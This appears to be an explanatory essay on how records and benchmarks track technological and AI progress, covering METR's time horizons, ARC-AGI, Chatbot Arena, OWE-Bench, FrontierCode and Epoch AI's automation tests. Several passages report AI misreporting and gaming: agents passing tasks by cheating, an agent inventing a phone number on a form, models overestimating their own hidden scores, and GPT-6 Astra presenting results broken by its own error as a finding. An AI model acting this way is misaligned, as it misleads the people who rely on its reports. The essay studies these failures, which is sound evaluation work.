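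In Koh and Magee's *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2008), lithium-ion batteries led on weight and lead-acid batteries led on cost. A phone maker and a maker of car starter batteries could therefore both have followed the best available technology and chosen different products.

Products seem to follow a record only when its design can be manufactured, though that isn't sufficient. Green's 25% cell of 1999 covered only 4 cm² and needed expensive silicon and several rounds of the light-based patterning that chipmakers use. Finding cheaper ways to get the same effects took manufacturers much of the next quarter-century. The 2026 silicon records come from Longi, which mass-produces modules, and its record cell is a suitable size for one. Supercomputers fit this pattern too, since the record machines consist of thousands of similar units that smaller customers can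 buy in smaller numbers.

Chinese trains are the clearest counterexample. In December 2010 a train from the CRH380A family reached 302 mph. China built that family in large numbers for regular service, but the trains never carried passengers at close to that speed. The operator could have run them faster without any new invention, but it would have had to spend more on power and maintenance, and the trains would have made more noise.

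The third explanation relies on a pattern that economists call an experience curve. If cost is C₁ for the first unit and Q is the total number made so far, then

C = C₁ × Q^(−b)

and each doubling of Q multiplies cost by 2^(−b). With b = 0.32, every doubling cuts cost by about 20%. Solar modules have done at least that well since the 1970s, and their price has fallen from around $100 per watt to about ten cents. Lithium-ion batteries had a similar fall. Koh and Magee saw no trend in their data, which ended in 2005, that would bring any rival past lead-acid on cost, but lithium-ion packs have since fallen to about the same price or below.

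Falling cost explains a product's spread better than its gains in performance. China built more than 30,000 miles of high-speed railway by the end of 2025 and learned to build it cheaply, but it used the savings to connect more cities at 217 mph rather than to run trains faster. Technologies can also improve without commercial production. *Rapid Improvements with No Commercial Production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) examined 13 technologies that became much better or cheaper before anybody sold them, through new materials, new processes and smaller features. Perovskite cells improved in the same way for most of their history. A technology's records can therefore rise steeply before its experience curve has begun.

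These cases are weak evidence for a general rule. Three yes-or-no explanations allow eight combinations, and three technologies can cover at most three of them. Someone who knows whether products followed a measure can also easily convince themselves that buyers did or didn't want it improved. It would be fairer to write down the answers before checking the products, for example by judging demand from the extra price customers already pay for a faster or more efficient version.

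A large sample would help, but no study seems to measure the lag from a record to a product of equal performance across many technologies. Koh and Magee's long series track only performance. The closest study may be Gross and colleagues' *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (2018), which found that energy technologies took between 20 and almost 70 years to go from invention to widespread use. That period starts before a record and ends after a first sale. Like the military-to-civil aircraft lags, the figures also leave out cases that had not reached the end point.

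## How the leading points on AI capability curves are produced

Charts of AI progress usually plot the test scores of leading models against the models' release dates. Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers grade in the same way for every model. Anyone with access to the model and the tasks can repeat the test, so a benchmark record seems more reliable than a train's recorded speed in 1905. But the score also depends on factors other than the model, which *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists as the version of the benchmark, the instructions and tools the model gets, the computing it may use, the method of grading and the date of the test. A change in any of these can move a point on the chart even if the model stays the same.

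Elicitation is the effort, tools and computing that testers use to get the best result out of a model. A language model by itself only produces text, so to let it work on a task, testers connect it to software called a scaffold, which carries out the model's commands and feeds back the results. Researchers call the combination an agent. Testers can raise the score with a better scaffold, a larger budget or more attempts. They can also raise it by entering the best of several versions of the model or publishing the best of several results.

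### How METR times its tasks

The best-known chart of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, which first published it in March 2025. It plots each model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time, on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours describe the difficulty of the work, not how long the model spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

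In the first half of 2026, METR's chart used a version of the test with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people usually attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

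*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked valid human times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. In a research note, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task that an expert put at eight hours could therefore plausibly take anywhere from two to thirty-two hours.

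METR's averages also leave out the people who failed, much like a table of adoption times that leaves out unfinished lags. Someone who gave up after five hours would have needed more than five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for the failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47%.

Another error runs in the opposite direction. The people METR times start each task without prior context, so they probably take longer than a professional doing similar work in a familiar job. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours.

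### Fitting the success curve

METR first tries an agent on a small set of practice tasks, where its staff choose a scaffold and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. They then run the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set, up to a limit on time and computing, and mark each run as a pass or a fail. Finally, they fit a curve to the results. In a slightly rearranged form, its formula is

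p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, p is 98% for a one-minute task, 82% for a one-hour task and 30% for a 48-hour task.

METR averages the six runs rather than keeping the best, so although its chart is a record curve across models, each point shows a model's typical performance on the test. A leaderboard can rise without any progress because more attempts tend to produce a higher best score. This effect is much weaker in METR's chart than in athletics.

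A model's average success rate can combine tasks it always completes with tasks it always fails. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, had mixed results on another third, and failed every time on the rest, so retrying those would not have helped a user.

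The horizon also depends on the choice of curve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to nine hours, although the altered results were strictly better. A steep curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there make it fit poorly. The fitting procedure therefore produces a flatter curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its procedure, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

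Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on the chart. Their model also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

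At the upper end, the main problem was a shortage of tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR put the horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, although only five of the 228 tasks were that long. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and a few tasks could change such a result substantially. Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 12 hours to just over seven when METR excluded the publicly available tasks, almost entirely because the model had scored highly on a few machine-learning problems in that group. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 was simply good at that type of problem. If so, its measured horizon depends on how many such problems the test contains.

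### The trend through the leading models

METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates and fits a straight line through the models that led when they came out. If the line passes through horizons h₁ and h₂ on two dates, the doubling time is

D = time between the dates / log₂(h₂ / h₁)

Stine's choice of scale guaranteed that his speed curve would reach infinity on some date, but METR's method does not predetermine its trend in this way. Nguyen and Fithian, who do not dispute the exponential growth, point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the growth comes from the data.

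The doubling time is also more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every task were half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve and the line would shift downwards with the same slope. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although one plausible type of error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. Testing this would require data that METR has not published.

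The choice of period makes more difference. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point. Over one year, a 210-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and a 135-day one by 6.5.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of longer and harder tasks with checkable answers, though they succeed only half the time at that length. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half eight-hour days, which is less than the working week described in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

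The leading time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Growing from one hour to 27 hours over those 20 months took 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The fitted doubling time is somewhat shorter, at 3.6 months. The 4.2-month figure uses only the two endpoints and ignores all the models in between, and the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

Two neighbouring points are an even worse guide. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. Taken alone, these estimates imply a doubling every two months, but the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data were also consistent with hardly any improvement.

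In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the leading horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. She wrote in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), that the Opus 4.6 result already made this forecast look much too conservative, though she did not take the exact number literally. METR reported 27 hours in November, close to her original figure. The new tasks make this an imperfect check, but the forecast based on several years of data seems to have held up better than the revision prompted by one data point.

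METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon on the chart does not mean AI can do any eight-hour job. The tasks cover only a few fields and are self-contained and clearly specified, while most work depends on other people and on knowledge built up over time. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It does not publish a horizon at 99% success because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. The November update added open-ended work that calls for judgement, and models did less well on it. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

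### Which models reach the chart

METR tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited staff and skips some releases. In August 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time-horizon estimate. An evaluation takes at least a week or two, partly because people have to check for runs in which the agent passed by cheating. In June 2026, METR said it could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert discusses this case under the heading of cheating.

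METR publishes horizons only for public models, and companies often have stronger ones in-house, so a chart of public models can lag behind the true frontier. The TOP500 list has the same problem if China has faster supercomputers than it submits. Companies sometimes let outsiders examine their internal work, but they then have a say in what the outsiders can report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

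### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

The system a company sells sometimes differs from the one that set its record, even though both have the same name. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its model o3, and the organisation ARC Prize tested a preview on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model that year, had scored about 5%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again.

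| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% | about $4,500 |
| Preview, 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% | about $26 |
| Released o3, medium setting | 53% | about $1.50 |

The preview costs are ARC Prize's estimates, because the preview never had a public price. For part of 2025, ARC Prize thought the true costs might have been several times higher.

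OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model used less compute at every setting, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, which was allowed, but had not trained the released model on them.

The preview's 87.5% was a very poor guide to the score of the o3 that went on sale, but it was a good forecast of later products. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro, which anyone could pay to use, scored 90.5% on the same test for about $12 per puzzle. The preview had come a year earlier and cost almost 400 times as much per puzzle.

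In 2025, ARC Prize began plotting scores against cost per task, marking results from preview systems, and leaving runs that cost more than $10,000 in total off its main leaderboard. Readers can now see that two similar scores may cost very different amounts to achieve.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, is a leaderboard that ranks AI models by public vote. Users type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which was enough for second place.

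The model with that rating was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, as Meta mentioned in small print. The version of Maverick that developers could download was different, and it came 32nd, with a rating of roughly 1270, when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and revised its own policies to make ratings fairer and easier to reproduce.

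Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of private testing on Chatbot Arena. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the months before the Llama 4 release. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best rating benefits from luck as well as quality. To show how much ratings vary by chance, they entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052. LMArena disputed parts of the study and defended pre-release testing as a service open to all developers.

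A single pair is thin evidence, but it gives a rough idea of the effect's size. If 17 points is a typical gap between identical models, their scores have a standard deviation of about 12, and the best of 27 would be expected to score about 24 points above their average. The two Mavericks were nearly 150 points apart, so most of that gap must have come from real differences between the versions. Repeated testing would have helped Meta discover which style of answer voters liked.

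### The case for best-case testing

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that best-case tests are necessary alongside tests of the ordinary product under ordinary conditions, provided that the testers say what they did. The o3 and Llama 4 cases, taken alone, might suggest using only the ordinary product under ordinary conditions.

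Benchmark scores can overstate an AI agent's ability if developers trained the model on problems very similar to the test. They can also understate it, because an agent may fail for unrelated reasons, such as a website that asks it to prove it is human. In a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, it is impractical for a person to step in each time. Measuring average performance requires large samples, but someone who wants to know the most an agent can do may learn more from a few expensive attempts in which people help it past incidental obstacles. Anthropic, for example, spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run.

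Kapoor and colleagues call such tests open-world evaluations. They involve long, messy tasks, often in real settings, and researchers judge them by reading the agent's logs closely. The main argument for these tests is that they give early warning. An ability that an agent shows today only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread, and governments and companies need time to prepare. A benchmark average may not rise noticeably until much of that time has passed.

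In the first experiment, an agent had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. This was meant to test the agent's handling of paperwork more than its programming. The paperwork included security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and a scaffold called OpenClaw. After two practice runs that stopped short of submission, it built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

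People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. The logs also recorded the agent inventing a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing.

The experiment cost about $1,000, but only about $25 of that went to developing and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Without prompting, it eventually found a cheaper way to check, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A chart that listed the price of an AI-made app as $1,000 would have been accurate for this run, but that figure is about 40 times the cost of development and submission, the part that mattered most. Preparing the computer and accounts also took about eight hours of human work,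 though anyone submitting many apps could reuse most of that setup.

The early-warning argument is convincing here because the demonstration was so close to ordinary use. The model was on sale to the public and $25 is within almost anyone's budget, whereas nobody could have copied the X-15's record flight. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it so that the company could prepare for large numbers of automated submissions.

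Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single success shows feasibility but may be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. If 14 teams each made one attempt with an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, there would be a 51% chance that at least one team succeeded. The experimenters also usually write the only accounts of these tests, so readers may never hear about the failed attempts. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the logs, documenting every intervention, and reporting success rates over repeated attempts or per dollar where that is affordable. They also warn that agents cannot be reliably ranked on a test that is run only a few times.

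### An audit of the data behind forecasts

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but audited the public data instead after finding that it could not support the planned analysis. The audit covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to 12 August 2026. Costa recorded 144 dated events, such as model releases, test results and corrections, and traced each result to its source. The sample is not a complete list of systems, so its percentages do not describe the whole field. Costa identified three bottlenecks.

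Measurements of different things rarely cover the same systems. A forecaster who wants to predict time horizons from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, needs both figures for the same models. Only seven of the 62 systems in the sample had both. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate but no METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026. The gaps are not random, because companies had largely stopped disclosing compute, so a formula fitted to the seven systems with both figures may not apply to newer models.

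Changes between versions of a test can also alter the measured trend. For seven models that METR had measured on both the original and the second version of its time-horizon test, Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of the two results and got a slope of 1.21. A doubling on the old version therefore corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. At that slope, a trend that doubled every seven months on the old test would have doubled every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models. The 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from 1.02 to 1.39, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Costa calculated that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models measured on both versions.

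The comparison can also depend on the scale used for the scores. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With plain percentages, the slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 1.31, which suggests that the newer test widens the differences between models. With a scale based on the odds of a correct answer, the slope was 0.98, which suggests that the tests differ mainly in difficulty. The odds-based scale gives more weight to gains near 100%, such as a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors.

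The last bottleneck is the number of independent sources. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. Given this uneven spread, Costa put the diversity of the results at the equivalent of 1.85 equally represented sources. Any bias in how METR chooses or times tasks would affect most of the data, and there are few other long-running measurements to check it against.

The 73% may overstate METR's share, because the audit has both a 50% and an 80% horizon for 26 models, and each pair comes from a single fitted curve. These pairs would account for exactly 52 results. Counting each model once would reduce METR's share to about 58%, but it would also leave only 45 results in the record.

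## From AI test scores to accepted work

The best public models fail about half the time at METR's 27-hour horizon. Someone deciding whether to give a model a real job of that length would also want to know how consistently it succeeds, whether its work would hold up in untested conditions, and whether the person who requested the work would accept it. Several groups measured losses in performance from these three sources in 2026, but they used different tasks and models, and some of the losses overlap, so a forecaster can't just multiply them together.

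### Repeated attempts

Suppose that an agent succeeds with probability p each time it tries a task, and that the attempts are independent. Over k attempts,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance that every attempt succeeds = p^k

If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt (p = 0.5) and makes eight attempts (k = 8), it succeeds at least once 99.6% of the time but succeeds every time only 0.4% of the time. It would suit someone who can try eight times and keep whatever worked, but would be useless to someone who needs eight correct results in a row. The second user needs reliability, which is how consistently a system succeeds when people repeat the same kind of task.

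When an agent finds some tasks much harder than others, putting its average p into the formulas overstates the benefit of retrying and understates how often the agent succeeds every time. GPT-5, for example, always passed about a third of the tasks near its two-hour horizon and always failed another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, its average would be 50%. But in eight attempts at a randomly chosen task, it would have only a 67% chance of succeeding at least once and a 33% chance of succeeding every time.

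Switching to another company's model after a failure may not help much either. *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, by Toloka, which sells data and testing to AI developers, compared agents on tasks that required them to follow business policies. When models from two different labs both failed a task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. A business that uses one lab's model to check another's would therefore catch fewer mistakes than if their errors were independent. More expensive models didn't reliably do better. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at $4.24 a task, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost $7.22 and scored lower.

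### Horizons at stricter success rates

METR's success curve can be rearranged to give the length of task, t, that an agent completes with any chosen probability p:

t = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

As before, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR publishes horizons at both 50% and 80%, which are enough to calculate β. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, METR first reported about 2 hours 42 minutes at 50% and 32 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about five, which makes β about 0.86. Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, had horizons of about 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of almost 11, which makes β about 0.58. Opus 4.5 therefore had a much longer horizon at 50% but a slightly shorter one at 80%.

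The table applies both slopes to a 27-hour horizon. The last column uses a different curve, in which the agent has the same chance of going wrong in each hour of the task.

| Success rate | 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one | Slope of Opus 4.5 | Constant chance of failure per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours | 2.5 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours | 38 minutes | 4.1 hours |
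| 95% | 53 minutes | 11 minutes | 2 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 38 seconds | 24 minutes |

A model that finishes half of all 27-hour tasks might therefore be dependable only on tasks of a few minutes, but the bottom row is an extrapolation. The slopes come from an earlier set of tasks and from models that were a year old by the time METR reported the 27-hour figure. The choice of curve alone moves the 99% horizon from under a minute to almost half an hour. Faulty tasks also affect this horizon, because if one task in 50 is impossible to pass, no agent can reach 99% at any task length.

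Direct measurement is possible but expensive. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester would need about 300 independent runs with no failures. Most research groups could not afford the skilled human time needed just to establish how long that many 27-hour tasks take.

### Conditions the agent has not seen

Engineers can test a design only on the cases they have, but its users will apply it to others. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in November, measured how much the performance of AI agents' work drops from the first set of cases to the second. Its 26 tasks include speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft and rebuilding machine parts from drawings.

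An agent has between 4 and 18 hours for each task. It starts with a working solution to improve, some documentation, and examples or tests. A separate program then grades the work on cases the agent could not see or query. For the aircraft, a simulator flies the design on 34 hidden flights that vary the wind and how accurately the aircraft is built. There is no pass mark. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% means an estimated ceiling on what anyone could achieve with current technology.

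Fourteen models each made eight attempts at every task. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with an average of 54.6%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%. To measure how much unseen conditions lowered scores, Cole and colleagues regraded the same work on the cases the agents had been given, which they could do for 21 of the tasks. Scores on those cases were 18 points higher on average. The three strongest models would have scored 64% instead of 48% on a benchmark that used only the visible cases.

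Cole and colleagues call this difference the deployment gap, although nobody had deployed the work and the hidden cases were still ones that the test's designers chose. Its size depended on how the two sets of cases were related:

| Relation of hidden cases to visible ones | Average gap | Share of the gap that agents expected |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way | 10.6 points | about a fifth |
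| Visible cases came with their answers | 20.9 points | about half |
| Different by design | 23.8 points | about a quarter |

A forecaster cannot apply one standard discount to every test score. On five of the nine tasks in the first row, the gap was about three points or less. On two tasks it was around 70 points, because the agents had to build models that would work on unfamiliar machines or in new regions. Leaving those two out reduces the overall average gap from 18 points to 12.

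The agents were also poor at predicting the gap between their two scores. Cole and colleagues gave each model the log of each of its runs and asked it to forecast both scores. All fourteen models overestimated their hidden scores, by an average of 21 points, and the forecast gap was only 5.5 points. On the two tasks with the largest gaps, they forecast hidden scores of 75–82%, but the actual scores were 24–33%.

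The failures were often easy to understand. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote a program that rebuilt two example parts perfectly from their drawings, but on a hidden bracket it produced a short, straight block instead of a leaning upright. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up MicroPython, a small version of the Python language. It sped up the practice programs rather than the language and measured its progress only on them. On the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden ones.

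Telling agents to be more careful did not fix this. On two tasks, Cole and colleagues gave finished runs another hour and told some of the agents to keep a change only if it did better on the visible cases. Those agents resubmitted their work unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% for the others, but they scored no better. More checks on the visible cases could not reveal problems that those cases didn't cover.

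Visible scores were still useful for choosing between attempts. Using the hidden grades to pick the best of eight attempts would raise Fable 5.2's average from 54.6% to 68.3%, but a user can't see those grades. Across the models, picking the attempt with the highest visible score achieved about half of the possible gain. The retry formula assumes that the user can always recognise a success, which was only partly true in this test.

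The scores are low partly because of how Cole and colleagues chose the tasks. They rejected any task on which a leading agent averaged two-thirds of the way to the ceiling, and kept 26 of the roughly 400 that had passed automated checks. This filter probably widened the gap, since a task looks harder when work on it tends to fail the hidden cases. It may also have exaggerated the progress from Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 29.1%, to Fable 5.2, because Fable 5.1 was one of the four models used to decide which tasks were hard enough and Fable 5.2 was not.

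### Code that a maintainer would merge

In an open-source software project, code that passes its tests still needs approval from a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, before it is merged into the project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

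This is the cleanest measurement of the loss between a passed test and accepted work, because the same code was judged in both cases. It covers agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, which are now old. METR does not treat the result as a basic limit on what the agents could do, because they had no chance to revise their code in response to comments, as a human developer would have. Some of the refusals were also probably for bugs that better hidden tests would have caught, so adding METR's loss to OWE-Bench's would count those failures twice.

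Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainer's judgement into a benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues presented the first version in June in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026) and argued that testing correctness alone was no longer enough. For the October version, presented in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria. A solution that fails any criterion marked as blocking scores zero, and otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

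Many of the criteria concern things the instructions leave out. For example, a user might report a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part, and a thorough agent finds and fixes both. Other criteria cover whether the agent followed the project's conventions or reused existing code.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at the launch, 45.5%. That average could come from solutions that all meet a little under half of the criteria by weight, or from a mix of zeros and nearly perfect solutions, so it does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of its work.

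Three models have scores on both versions of FrontierCode and on two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks with detailed instructions. Most of these scores come from *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition's announcement of its own model.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% | 53.3% | 42.8% |
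| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Scores fall by about 40 points from the first column, which measures working code, to the third, which measures code worth merging. Much of that drop could come from harder tasks rather than a stricter standard for acceptable work, because the columns use different tasks. SWE-2 and Kimi K3 score almost as low on Terminal-Bench 4, in the second column, as on FrontierCode 2.0, even though Terminal-Bench 4 also has detailed instructions.

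The table also shows how an easier test can hide differences between models. SWE-2 was three points behind GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 1.1 and 19 points behind on version 2.0. Cognition did not help its own model by making the test harder, which is some reassurance about its motives.

FrontierCode may be stricter than real maintainers. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition kept finding subtle problems when it reviewed the originals. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in code the maintainers had accepted. Some human work that passed review would presumably lose points under FrontierCode's criteria too.

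### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Software is unusual in having maintainers, tests and a long public record of accepted changes. Epoch AI wanted to know about other kinds of work, so it examined its own. It had come to doubt benchmarks that try to represent the whole economy, the best known of which is OpenAI's GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* praises the effort that went into GDPval but argues that models soon overtook its human standard, as they had on most other benchmarks. Grading is another complication. OpenAI designed GDPval for expert human graders, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that many published results come from a version graded by a language model.

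In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand some of his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. Epoch then built a larger test. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague's work.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The work on every task would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it, so they did not treat the score as 65% of the way to automation. The unmet requirements also tended to be the harder ones. For example, models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

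GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do, which would have been especially damaging if nobody had noticed. In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 put far too much information into one chart, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

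The formula for repeated success helps explain why a model can meet 65% of the requirements and still produce no finished work. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with a probability of 65%. It would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. To have an even chance of meeting all ten, it would need to meet each one about 93% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, since a misunderstanding at the start can ruin several of them at once. Even so, scores can rise a long way before the amount of acceptable work rises much, and then it can rise quickly.

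Hong and colleagues have already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once AI can do it, the average score on the remaining tasks will understate progress.

### When scores are too low

A solution can also fail because the test is faulty. Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified (September 2026) reports that OpenAI audited some of the benchmark's tests and found that many rejected correct solutions. METR's study started from the changes that passed, so it could not correct for this. Suppose 60% of an agent's solutions pass the tests and maintainers would merge half of those, or 30% of the total. If they would also merge a quarter of the solutions that failed, the true figure is 40%. The test score would still be too high, but by 20 percentage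 points instead of 30.

Graders' mistakes are common enough to be worth checking for. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch's latest reviews of benchmarks marked one as verified and three as flawed, while four others had not published enough information for a verdict. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the FrontierCode benchmark's grading in some detail but labels the benchmark "Not enough info". Mistakes can also favour the models. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medical multiple-choice exams, where a model gains points by always guessing, though a doctor would not want a guess presented as an answer.

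Testing conditions can also lower scores. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* says that the first runs on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, probably did not get the models' best performance. On OWE-Bench's aircraft task, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14 points higher when Cole and colleagues told it that it had eight hours instead of four. Most of the eight-hour runs still finished within four hours, and no run in either group reached its limit. Opus seems to read the deadline early on and plan less work when it is short. Testing it only with the four-hour deadline would have underestimated it.

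### How quickly acceptance is improving

Four measures of acceptable or useful work have results from two dates:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index: projects done at least as well as by a paid professional | 2.5%, October 2025 | 15.8%, 2026 |
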